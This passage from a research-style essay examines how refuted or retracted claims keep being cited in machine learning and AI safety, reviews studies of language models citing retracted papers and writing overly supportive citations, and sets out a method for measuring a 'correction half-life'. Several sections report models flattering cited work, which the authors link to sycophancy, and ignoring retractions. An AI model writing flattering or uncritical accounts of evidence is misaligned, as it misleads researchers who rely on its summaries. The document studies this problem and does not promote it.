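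Other commenters objected that 1a3orn had misdescribed the policy paper. Its authors had not proposed banning existing open-weight models, and had written in a footnote that "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky". 1a3orn conceded that the post should have paid more attention to the difference, but replied that the authors were making predictions about distant models while recommending action soon. Some of the confusion also came from the other side. According to another commenter, one of the SecureBio study's authors had recently said that releasing Llama 2 had already harmed everyone on Earth.

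The audit therefore found that the claim lacked adequate support, not that it had been refuted. Controlled comparisons came later. In January 2024, RAND, an American research institute, reported that teams using 2023 language models and the internet to plan a mock attack did not produce significantly better plans than teams using the internet alone. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in 2025, people using the newer Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans than people with only the internet. Neither study tested whether anyone could carry out a plan, but their different results are consistent with the argument that findings for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

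### Corrections in the comments

Machine learning conferences offer critics few ways to correct a paper, so in AI safety some corrections are made in forum comments. These can be quick, and they can correct the critic as well as the original claim. 1a3orn made the ending of the post more tentative after readers objected to it. Kaufman had argued that the tank experiment could only have taken place five to ten years before the 1992 article. A commenter pointed him to Kanal and Randall's 1964 paper, and he added a note saying he had been wrong.

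Comments can also lead to changes in a paper. For the SecureBio study, researchers gave one copy of Llama 2 extra training on specialist papers. Critics objected that any danger then came from those papers, which were already public. After this and other criticism, from 1a3orn among others, the researchers posted a revised version, in which they wrote that the extra training had made essentially no difference. 1a3orn complained that they hadn't reported an experiment to support this.

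Someone who follows only formal references can miss corrections made elsewhere. For example, the SecureBio author made a concession about the control group in a comment under 1a3orn's post.

Comment threads also mix corrections with arguments about motives, which references and grant records can't establish. 1a3orn noted that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had supported many of the organizations in the citation chain, and suggested that it might have got the conclusions it wanted. Commenters replied that people at organizations it funds generally choose their own topics. They added that it had also funded the institute of a researcher who argued that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making biological weapons.

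### How chains fail, and how often

None of these investigators chose claims at random. Greenberg picked one that mattered to patients and guided research on their disease. Branwen and Kaufman looked for the source of a story that people already suspected was a legend. 1a3orn checked only the policy paper's citations about biological weapons, and guessed that its other citations were of similar quality.

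Cases like these can show how a citation chain fails. Authors leave out contrary data, drop a word of doubt, or cite several sources that all depend on the same weak study. People sometimes also cite such cases as evidence of how often this happens, which they can't establish. *Micropublications*, a proposal for linking published claims to their evidence, credits Greenberg's work with showing that citation distortion "remains a common and unaddressed problem". His 2009 study found that such distortion was common in the literature on one claim about one disease. To estimate a rate for AI safety, someone would have to draw claims at random from its papers and forum posts and trace every one, including those nobody has reason to doubt.

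## Language models that learn from and write citations

Authors who once copied references from other papers can now get them from a language model. In a survey by Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), reported in *GHOSTCITE*, 75 of the 86 researchers who answered the question said they used AI tools in their research. Of those 75, 13 admitted citing AI-suggested papers without reading them.

A model could keep a refuted claim in circulation if it trained on papers that carry no correction, or if it describes a disputed paper more favourably than a human author would. Tests of the first possibility have mostly used retracted papers and officially corrected texts, which leave a clear record of what was wrong. Nobody seems to have run a similar test with rebutted machine learning papers.

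### Retracted papers in training data

Gracia counted citations to retracted papers and also searched for such papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models. The collection contained about 12,200 of the 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, or roughly one in three. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Not all of these papers are wrong. The notices gave errors or unreliable results as a reason for 27% of them, but plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%.

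Gracia used European law rather than science to study what models answer about corrected texts. When an EU act contains a mistake, the EU publishes a correction, but the original text stays online. For example, the French version of one directive originally required people to keep certain records for "at least one year", which was corrected to two.

Gracia asked five models 59 questions about such passages without giving them any documents. Of the 295 answers, 57 gave the uncorrected version, 70 gave the corrected one and 168 gave neither. The uncorrected version made up 45% of the answers that gave either version, about what random guessing between the two would produce. With so few questions, the true rate could be from 31% to 60%. Only one answer included any form of "I don't know."

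Gracia then showed the models both versions of each passage and asked which one applies:

| What the models saw | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| The two passages alone | 53% |
| The passages and the name of the act | 53% |
| The same, with each passage dated and labelled as original or correction | 93% |

Without labels, the four larger models picked whichever passage came second at least 82% of the time. With labels, they chose correctly 99–100% of the time, while the smallest model did so 65% of the time. The labelled test was easy because the labels identified the correction. It doesn't show that labels in the training data would work as well as labels in the prompt.

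The study has other weaknesses. A single AI model, Claude, did the readings and graded the answers, and the only human reviewer, a law student, checked just a few examples. Six quality checks failed, including the first check on matching retracted papers. Gracia kept the matching rule, examined 150 more matches, found 145 correct and adjusted the count accordingly. Gracia also co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool.

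One result went against the idea that uncorrected training data cause the wrong answers. A model with extra training on legal texts preferred the uncorrected version in 53.0% of pairs, no more often than the same model without that training (54.6%).

### Do chatbots mention retractions?

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had been corrected or had drawn serious concerns. The researchers asked the model 30 times to rate the quality of each paper from its title and abstract. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers averaged at least three stars out of four.

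They also took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. The model gave a positive answer about a claim on the earliest known species of cheetah, although the only fossil supporting the claim was a forgery and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012. Some of the other positive answers may have been correct. The model's answers consistently expressed doubt about only five claims, three of them about Covid-19.

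Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, directly asked three open-weight models whether each of 161 prominent retracted papers had been retracted. Without internet access, the models answered no for 82% to 88% of the papers. They did have some relevant information, since they called the remaining 12% to 18% retracted but only about 0.1% of papers in good standing. They often gave wrong reasons even when their answers were right.

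Retraction labels helped here too. Three papers in the comparison set turned out to have titles beginning with "RETRACTED:", and the three models recognized them as retracted in eight of nine cases. In the 2025 study, the researchers accidentally entered two retraction notices in place of abstracts, and GPT-4o-mini gave those papers barely more than one star.

A chatbot that can search the web could check whether a paper has been retracted, but it may not. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked every tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and also asked whether the paper had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three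 tools designed for researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not get all five right for any paper.

The scoring was strict. A tool that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction got no credit. The overviews and lists of articles better reflect how an author might come across a paper. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper in these without a warning in two of 15 cases, and SciSpace did so in eight.

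A model can look worse on some tests because it is better at finding the right paper. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested chatbots with questions based on 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted papers in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. But ChatGPT was the best at identifying the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek may have failed to find the papers.

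All these tests used models older than the strongest ones available in December 2026. The most recent example is a single anecdote in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026). They asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, and it recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017.

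### How models phrase citations

Liu and colleagues also used their 1,746 language-processing papers to study how language models describe the work they cite. They removed the citation sentences and had six models fill the gaps. Each model received the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading, the title of the citing paper and the number of works the missing sentence had cited. It had to suggest the same number of real papers and write a new sentence. Another language model then classified each sentence as supporting, contrasting with or merely mentioning the cited work.

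Contrasting citations made up 19.3% of the human authors' citations but only 10.7% to 17.2% of the models'. Supporting citations made up 21.3% of the human authors' citations, and five of the six models had a higher share, up to 41% for GPT-5.1. Where the human sentence was contrasting, the models wrote a supporting one in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases. Where it was supporting, they wrote a contrasting one in only 3.6% to 7.6%.

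For example, of 1,000 human citations, about 193 would be contrasting and 213 supporting. GPT-5.1 replaced 29% of contrasting citations with supporting ones, which would be 56 of the 193. At the highest rate of the reverse replacement for any model, only 16 of the 213 supporting citations would become contrasting.

The models had not seen the original sentences, so they were guessing what the author wanted to say rather than softening a criticism they had read. Most of these models produced too many supporting sentences. Always guessing the most common type of citation would not explain this, because most citations are neutral, and a model that did so would produce too few supporting sentences as well as too few contrasting ones.

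The models also don't seem to have been especially likely to replace criticism with support. GPT-5.1 wrote supporting sentences for 41% of all citations, but for 29% of those where the original sentence was contrasting. It apparently picked up some of the disagreement from the surrounding text, but was too favourable overall.

These figures don't show how models treat refuted claims, because many contrasting citations only name a baseline. The models' choice of papers may be more relevant. In contrasting citations, they chose papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the human authors did. In supporting citations, they chose papers with up to about 4.5 times as many citations as the human choices. A rebuttal is necessarily newer than its target and usually much less cited, so a model that tends to choose older, heavily cited papers is likely to leave it out.

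The labels seem reasonably reliable. The model that assigned them agreed moderately well with three human annotators (κ = 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When a second model assigned the labels, contrasting citations made up an even smaller share of the six models' citations, at 5% to 10%.

Giving GPT-5.1 live web search left its favourable tone essentially unchanged. Liu and colleagues suggest that one cause may be sycophancy, models' tendency to be too agreeable. All six models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026, but newer models won't necessarily be more critical. *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026), an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study which found that the newest models almost never invented references but were more sycophantic than earlier ones.

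Nobody has shown that language models have made published papers less critical. Authors can tell a model what point to make and edit its output. Detecting a change would require comparing contrasting citations in papers from before and after these tools became common. The human citations in Liu and colleagues' study can't serve as the "before" group, because they come from 2025 papers whose authors may have used language models.

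### Who checks the references?

Peer reviewers are unlikely to catch many of these problems. Of the 30 reviewers in Xu and colleagues' small survey, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected that a submission contained a fake one. The team also checked 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences and found that 604 had references that were untraceable or had seriously wrong details. The share of affected papers rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in preprints and biomedical articles and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 cited works that don't exist.

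An invented reference is a different problem from a real reference to a refuted claim, and is easier to detect. But it shows that some authors publish references without looking them up.

One error in Xu and colleagues' data also complicates the argument that authors who share a misprint must have copied it from one another. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a paper on a method called AugMix. The mistake may have come from the "cite" button on OpenReview, which supplies that wrong title. Authors who had read the paper could therefore have made the same error without copying it from one another.

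Of the 94 researchers whose survey responses Xu and colleagues used, 66 strongly supported automatic reference checks when authors submit a paper. Thelwall points out in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* that a conscientious author might well ask a language model to check references, but this may not work. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 100 references, half of them invalid, and enabled web search. On average, the models judged 38% correctly, which is worse than guessing.

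Models do better when they receive the text they need to check. In *SCIENTIST CREW*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) describe a system of AI agents that writes papers. One agent compares each citation sentence with the abstract of the cited paper. To test this agent, they changed five citations in a finished paper to point to the wrong works. In each of three runs, it found all five and raised no false alarms about six unchanged citations. This was a very small test by the system's own developers. The agent also found two real mistakes in an earlier paper written by the same system, including a wrong description of how one training method works.

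However, this kind of check would miss an accurate citation of a refuted claim. If someone cited "Privacy for Free" for the claim that condensing a dataset protects privacy, the agent would find that the paper supports the sentence. To flag the citation, the agent would also need information about the rebuttal.

For retractions, that information is easy to get. OpenAlex had already marked 392 of the 397 retracted papers that Gracia found there. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes using such records to grade AI systems that do research:

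score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

A system that gives 40 supporting citations, including two to retracted papers without a warning, would score 0.95. Most topics involve few retracted papers, so even a system that never checked for retractions would usually score close to 1. The score is more informative on topics where retractions are common.

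There seems to be no comparable database of rebuttals. To apply the same score to machine learning, someone would first have to find the preprints, blog posts and comments that dispute each paper and decide which are right.

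## How to measure a correction half-life

A collection of dated rebuttals would also let researchers measure how quickly a field takes them into account. A natural measure is the correction half-life, which is how long after a rebuttal it takes for the uncritical share to fall to half its starting value. The uncritical share is the fraction of citations relevant to the claim that treat it as sound and don't mention the rebuttal. Nobody seems to have published this measurement for machine learning or AI safety, but researchers in medicine, psychology and physics have already tried most of the methods it would need.

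### Two separate delays

A false claim can survive because nobody rebuts it or because nobody notices the rebuttal. The rebuttal delay is the time from the claim's publication to its first sound rebuttal, and the correction half-life starts when that delay ends.

Rebuttal delay and correction half-life can differ greatly for the same paper. Mesnil and colleagues challenged Doc2Vec's accuracy figure in the year it appeared, but the dispute was still little known eight years later. With word2vec, the rebuttal delay was six years, because it took that long for anyone to publicly document that the code didn't match the paper.

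Suppose critics rebut one claim six months after publication, and its half-life from then on is three years. They rebut another after three years, and its half-life is six months. Both claims take three and a half years from publication to reach the halfway point, but better publicity for rebuttals would help with the first, and more checking of published results would help with the second.

A long rebuttal delay can make even a fast response to the rebuttal useless. Northwestern University's *Flawed research not retracted fast enough to prevent spread of misinformation* (2022) reports that papers often circulate widely online before they are retracted, but people have usually stopped discussing them by the time the retraction appears.

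### Ageing papers and the "half-life of truth"

Citations to most papers fall with age, whether or not anyone has found a mistake. Reisz, Servedio and colleagues (2022), in *Loss of sustainability in scientific work*, measured the decline in about 600,000 papers from the journals of the American Physical Society. The chance that a new paper cites a particular older one was roughly proportional to

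(*k* + 1)(*t* + 1)<sup>−1.42</sup>

where *k* is the number of citations the older paper already has and *t* is its age in years. If two papers have the same number of earlier citations, a new paper is only about a fifth as likely to cite the one that is five years old as the one that is one year old. Someone who timed how long a rebutted paper takes to lose half its citations would partly be measuring this decline. A standard adjustment for age wouldn't solve the problem, because the most famous papers, which are also likely to attract critics, each decline at their own rate.

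The uncritical share is less sensitive to age. If ageing halves both the uncritical and the aware citations, the share stays the same.

Medical researchers have estimated a "half-life of truth", the time it takes for half of a set of published conclusions to stop being true. Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, examined 474 conclusions about cirrhosis and hepatitis from articles published between 1945 and 1999. In 2000, specialists judged 60% still true, 19% obsolete and 21% false, which gave a half-life of 45 years. The Rheumatologist's *Scientometrics & the Study of Being Wrong* reports the same half-life from Hall and Platell's 1997 study of surgical abstracts, and says 0.75% of the statements stopped being true each year. At a steady rate, that would be only about 34% in 45 years, so the two surgical figures are consistent only if some statements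 were false from the start or the rate varied.

The original method for the liver studies also overstated how long some conclusions survived. A conclusion from 1950 that had failed by 1960 counted as surviving for 50 years if the specialists first judged it in 2000. In an update, *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010) estimated the year each conclusion had failed and again found a half-life of 45 years.

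These estimates are closer to a rebuttal delay than to a correction half-life, because they don't show whether anyone kept citing the false conclusions. They also count obsolete conclusions as failures, whereas a study of corrections needs to separate obsolete claims from refuted ones.

*Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) came closer to measuring how authors respond. It tracked how articles cited two well-known 1993 studies that had linked vitamin E to better cardiovascular health. Large randomized trials later contradicted both studies. More than half of the articles that cited the 1993 studies in 2005 still cited them favourably, according to HealthDay's *Observational Studies Often Overshadow Clinical Research*.

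### The formula

Let *u*(*t*) be the uncritical share *t* years after the rebuttal. A simple model of its decline is

*u*(*t*) = *f* + (*u*<sub>0</sub> − *f*)e<sup>−*kt*</sup>

where *u*<sub>0</sub> is the share at the time of the rebuttal, *k* is the speed of the decline, and *f* is a floor that never corrects. There could be a floor because some authors copy old references, or because some read the rebuttal, reject it and don't mention it.

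Suppose that the share starts at 0.90, the floor is 0.20, and the share is 0.55 after two years. The correctable part, which is everything above the floor, has fallen from 0.70 to 0.35. It therefore halves every 2.0 years, and *k* = (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.347. But the correction half-life is the time until the whole share halves, from 0.90 to 0.45:

*T* = (1/*k*) ln[(*u*<sub>0</sub> − *f*)/(*u*<sub>0</sub>/2 − *f*)] = (1/0.347) ln(0.70/0.25) ≈ 3.0 years

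The higher the floor, the larger the difference between these two times. In the following table, the share always starts at 0.90 and the correctable part always halves in 2.0 years:

| Floor | Correction half-life |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 years |
| 0.20 | 3.0 years |
| 0.30 | 4.0 years |
| 0.40 | 6.6 years |
| 0.45 or more | Never reached |

A study should therefore report the floor as well as the half-life. Authors who respond to a correction could do so equally fast in two fields, but the half-lives could still be very different because one field has more authors who never respond.

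In the example, the starting share and the floor were known. In practice, researchers would have to estimate both together with the half-life, by finding the values that make the observed numbers of uncritical citations most likely. This method gives more weight to a year with 100 claim-relevant citations than to a year with ten.

The floor is the hardest of the three to estimate. A curve with no floor can also start at 0.90 and pass through 0.55 after two years. At one year, the two curves are less than one percentage point apart, while chance would typically move the observed share by about seven points in a year with 40 claim-relevant citations. At ten years, the shares would be 0.22 with the floor and 0.08 without it. Two years of data are therefore far too little to show whether some authors will never accept the correction. The half-life depends less on whether there is a floor, at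 3.0 years with it and 2.8 without it.

A half-life cannot always be estimated. Hardwicke and colleagues found that the share of favourable citations to the 1998 paper on ego depletion barely changed after the replication. A half-life fitted to such a small change would be meaningless, so one could report only that the share had not halved by 2019, when the data end.

### Shares, counts and a growing field

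Suppose 90 of 100 claim-relevant citations are uncritical in the year of the rebuttal, and 135 of 300 are uncritical three years later. The uncritical share has halved, from 90% to 45%, so the correction half-life is three years. But the number of citations that repeat the refuted claim has risen from 90 to 135.

Whether this is progress depends on how much the field has grown. If it published 10,000 papers in the earlier year and 30,000 in the later one, uncritical citations fell from 9 to 4.5 per 1,000 papers. If it published 10,000 in both years, they rose from 9 to 13.5 per 1,000. The refuted claim is then spreading, and the share of uncritical citations fell only because the dispute produced many more aware citations.

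The share can also stay high after a successful correction if authors who accept the rebuttal stop citing the paper. A study should therefore report the share, the number of uncritical citations, and that number per 1,000 papers in the field. Reisz and colleagues make a similar adjustment for growth by dividing the citations to each year's papers by the number expected if new papers were equally likely to cite any older paper.

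### How news of a correction spreads

The formula assumes that the share falls fastest immediately after the rebuttal. That would make sense if everyone received a notice at the same time, but researchers often hear about corrections from one another. LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor simulated this kind of spread in *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks* (2020). Memon and colleagues later based their study of retractions on this model.

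Each simulated person either hasn't heard of a false claim, believes it, or knows about its retraction. At each step, the program picks a person at random and pairs them with one of their contacts. A believer always convinces someone who hasn't heard the claim. A person who knows about the retraction always convinces a believer, but doesn't mention the retraction to someone who hasn't heard the claim, because it would be irrelevant.

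This gives the false claim a head start. Suppose 100 people can all meet one another, and one believes the claim while another knows about the retraction. The next meeting has about a 2% chance of spreading the claim and about a 0.02% chance of spreading the retraction. If 50 people believe the claim and still only one knows about the retraction, the chance of spreading the retraction rises to about 1%.

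In LaCroix and colleagues' model, everyone accepts a retraction as soon as they hear it. If people never stop passing on what they know, and a chain of contacts connects everyone, all false beliefs eventually disappear. But when people share news only for a limited time after hearing it, some believers never meet anyone who is still talking about the retraction, so they stay wrong permanently. This is one possible reason for the floor in the formula.

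False beliefs were most common when people shared news for an intermediate length of time, long enough to spread the claim but not the retraction. When the sharing period was very short, neither spread, and when it was long, the retraction caught up with the claim.

In simulations of 100 people sharing news for 200 steps, delaying the retraction could also leave fewer people with false beliefs at the end, because more people had heard the claim and found the retraction relevant. But a delay generally increases the number of people who believe the claim at some point, so this isn't a good reason to delay a correction.

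A retraction also worked better when it came from the person who had introduced the claim, because it could spread along the same paths as the claim. In another version, the population was split into two groups of 50. The settings imply an average of about 490 links inside each group and ten between them. A retraction was less successful when it began in a different group from the claim. The effect was small when the groups were less separated, and LaCroix and colleagues weren't sure why.

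Evidence for these predictions is limited. Memon and colleagues found mixed support among widely cited papers, and didn't test whether a delay helps in itself. Other network models have also turned out to be fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) showed that the benefits earlier work had found from fewer connections between scientists did not hold across different settings.

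The retraction model also assumes that people don't have partial beliefs, look for evidence or defend their reputations, and it leaves out journals and search engines that reach many people at once. There is also no way to convert its steps into years. LaCroix and colleagues say it suits claims that people accept without much thought and whose refutation is uncontroversial, so it is a poor guide to contested claims such as those about attention weights.

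The model is still useful for designing a study. If news spreads from person to person, the uncritical share should fall slowly at first, then faster, and then level off. Researchers could allow for this by adding a delay before the decline begins, as Raff did for yearly citations. They should also report the date after which the observed share stayed at or below half its starting value, because that date doesn't depend on a formula.

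### Choosing claims and dating rebuttals

A study should begin with a fixed rule for choosing claims, because famous disputes are unlikely to be typical. Poynard and colleagues divided the years 1945–1999 into five-year periods. For the non-randomized studies, they took the first suitable article in each period, then the last, then the second, then the second to last, and so on until they had 20. From each abstract, they copied the conclusion that seemed to best summarize the findings.

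For machine learning, researchers could draw papers at random from each year of the main conferences and write down each paper's central claim before looking for rebuttals. If critics had rebutted one claim in 20, researchers would need to check about 1,000 papers to find 50 rebuttals. Starting from a list of published rebuttals takes less work and is enough to study the correction half-life, but it can't show how long a typical error goes unchallenged.

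Specialists would then grade each claim as standing, obsolete, contested or refuted, without seeing its citation counts. Poynard and colleagues used six specialists, who didn't know the journal, authors, period or method behind a conclusion. They split three to three on whether a conclusion was still true in only nine of 474 cases. Machine learning claims could be harder to judge blind, because specialists will recognize many of them.

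The date of the rebuttal should be the day a sound version first became public. A critic may post a preprint, correct it a month later and present it at a conference the following year. Lawsen's reply to Apple's puzzle study, for example, initially included a mistaken calculation. Researchers should record all the dates, choose one by a rule set in advance, and check whether another choice changes the result.

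### Collecting and labelling the passages

The next step is to find every citing passage. Liu and colleagues, in their comparison of citations by people and language models, extracted 63,944 passages from the source files that authors had posted on arXiv. These files are easier to process than finished pages, but not every author posts them. The search should also cover the claim itself, because authors sometimes repeat it while citing only a review.

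A single passage can give the wrong idea of what an author thinks of the claim, as in Hong and Hong's paper on phase transitions. Ding and colleagues therefore combined all the paragraphs in which one paper discusses another before assigning labels. A study of corrections should do the same and count each citing paper once.

To allow for publication delay, researchers should date each passage by the paper's submission date. For many machine learning papers, they can use the date of the first arXiv version if it already contains the passage. Authors can add or remove citations in later versions, so those versions need a separate check.

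People or programs would then decide whether each paper uses the disputed claim and, if it does, whether it uses the claim uncritically. The labellers shouldn't see the paper's date, authors or venue, because these might influence their answers. They can't be completely blind to the date, because any passage that mentions the rebuttal must have been written after it.

### Checking the labels against people

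A language model can label thousands of passages cheaply, but researchers need to compare a sample of its labels with human ones. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

In Liu and colleagues' check, three people labelled 90 sentences as supporting, contrasting or mentioning, without seeing the model's labels. The model that did most of the labelling agreed with the human majority on 73% of them. That model had put 30 sentences in each class, so it would agree with the majority on one-third of them by chance, which gives κ = (0.73 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.60. A second model agreed with the majority on 60% of the sentences (κ = 0.39).

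The human labels were imperfect too. Of the original sentences for which GPT-5.1 had written a replacement, one person classed 23% as supporting and another 42%.

Ding and colleagues reported better agreement when they checked their model's labels on 150 pairs of papers, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.90 for the type of citation and 0.735 for whether it was positive, negative or neutral. Reading whole paragraphs may have helped, but the two studies also used different labels and papers, so they don't show which method is better.

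Models seem to have particular trouble detecting exaggeration. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,453 citations, mostly from machine learning. The models were good at separating correct citations from incorrect ones, but much worse at recognizing when a citation had turned a specific finding into a broader claim. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, their F1 scores on that category were between 0.28 and 0.53. F1 combines how many of the flagged cases are right with how many of the real cases the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. Two people who labelled errors independently also disagreed on some of them (κ = 0.763 on 15 examples from one source and 0.634 on 49 from another). Most of the errors were artificial, so results on naturally occurring ones could differ.

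This weakness matters for rebuttals that narrow a claim. A labeller has to distinguish "GPT-3's arithmetic scores jumped under exact match" from "language models gain abilities suddenly", although both may cite the same paper. None of these three studies examined whether a passage relied on a refuted claim, so a study of corrections would have to test its own labels.

Even a fairly accurate labeller can distort the half-life. Suppose that it gets 90% of the uncritical passages right and 90% of the aware ones. The share it reports is then

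observed share = 0.9*u* + 0.1(1 − *u*) = 0.1 + 0.8*u*

In the earlier example, the true share started at 0.90, so the observed share would start at 0.82. It would fall to half of that, 0.41, when the true share was about 0.39, so the measured half-life would be 3.8 years instead of 3.0. Researchers can reverse the calculation if they know the error rates, which they should estimate separately for each field and kind of text. Otherwise, a program that misreads informal forum posts could make AI safety and machine learning appear to differ when they don't.

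### Controls and incomplete data

Authors may become more or less critical of a paper as it ages, even if nobody has rebutted it. Researchers therefore need to match each refuted claim with controls, unrebutted claims from papers of the same age, field and popularity. They would assign the controls the refuted claim's rebuttal date and track all the claims in the same way, as in a difference-in-differences study.

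Close matches may be fairly easy to find. Memon and colleagues used strict matching and still found at least one control for 5,256 of 6,188 retracted papers. Half of the matched papers had 27 or more controls. They matched whole papers, though, so someone would still have to check that a control paper makes a comparable claim.

Recent rebuttals need care because their full effect isn't visible yet. Raff's model leaves out future years so that they don't count as years without citations. The same principle applies to half-lives. Suppose a study follows ten claims for four years, and the uncritical share halves after one, one, two and three years for four of them. Those four average 1.75 years, but the other six haven't reached the halfway point, so the median half-life is more than four years. Poynard and colleagues used a standard method for such data, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which includes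 unfinished cases for as long as they were observed.

Researchers won't be able to read some papers because of paywalls or missing files. Suppose they find 30 claim-relevant citations, 20 of them uncritical, and can't open ten more papers that probably use the claim. The uncritical share is then between 20/40 (50%), if none of the ten is uncritical, and 30/40 (75%), if all of them are. Reporting both limits is better than assuming that the missing papers resemble the others.

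### Comparing AI safety with machine learning

Machine learning and AI safety overlap so much that comparing them requires a rule for assigning claims to each field. One option is to sort claims by where they first appeared, counting safety workshops and the Alignment Forum as AI safety and the general conferences as machine learning. It would be better to put claims that matter to both fields in a third group, such as the claim about emergent abilities, which appeared in a machine learning journal but also matters to AI safety.

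There are also few suitable cases. Suppose that half-lives within each field typically vary by a factor of two, and that a study has ten claims from each. The estimated ratio between the fields would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction. If the measured half-life in AI safety were 1.5 times that in machine learning, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.9. With 40 claims from each field, the uncertainty would fall to a factor of about 1.4. Collecting thousands of passages about the same few claims wouldn't help much, because they all depend on the same disputes. Until there are more cases, researchers should publish the curve for each claim and avoid ranking the fields.

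Many people write in both fields and cite people they know. Liu and colleagues found that 9.8% of supporting citations were to work by the citing authors or their direct collaborators, compared with 7.3% of contrasting citations. A small, closely connected field might look slow to correct itself because a few authors keep citing their own papers. Researchers can calculate the uncritical share with and without these self-citations and collaborator citations, and check whether the result depends on a few prolific authors. They will miss some connections, since Liu and colleagues could trace a link through shared co-authors for only 26.5% of the human citations.

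Citation indexes leave out most forum posts, so researchers would have to collect the posts directly and treat links as citations. They would also have to save earlier versions in case an author edits a post after criticism. They should analyse papers and posts separately as well as together, because a post can change within hours while a published paper may never change. They also need a separate rule for comments, because a correction under a post doesn't make the post itself an aware citation.

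It would also help to record whether each rebuttal appeared in the same venue as the original claim. The simulation by LaCroix and colleagues suggests that a forum post might do little to correct a conference paper if few people read both. A difference between the fields could then come from where critics publish rather than how willing authors are to accept criticism.

Contested claims have no agreed refutation date. The claim about GPT-3's arithmetic has a clear rebuttal date, for example, but the broader claims about emergent abilities don't. Researchers should leave contested claims out of the main half-life estimate and measure how many citing authors mention the dispute. They can track that number without deciding which side is right.

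The most serious difficulty is that a study can include only errors someone has noticed. If AI safety had few critics, it might have few known errors and seem more reliable than it is. Researchers could have reviewers look for mistakes in a random sample of claims from each field, whether or not anyone has disputed them. Programs like the one Bianchi and colleagues built could do a first pass, and people could check the results.

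Two teams searching independently can estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's errors. If it found half of all errors, there are about 30 in total. The teams found 25 between them, so about five remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one team to find is likely to be hard for the other too.
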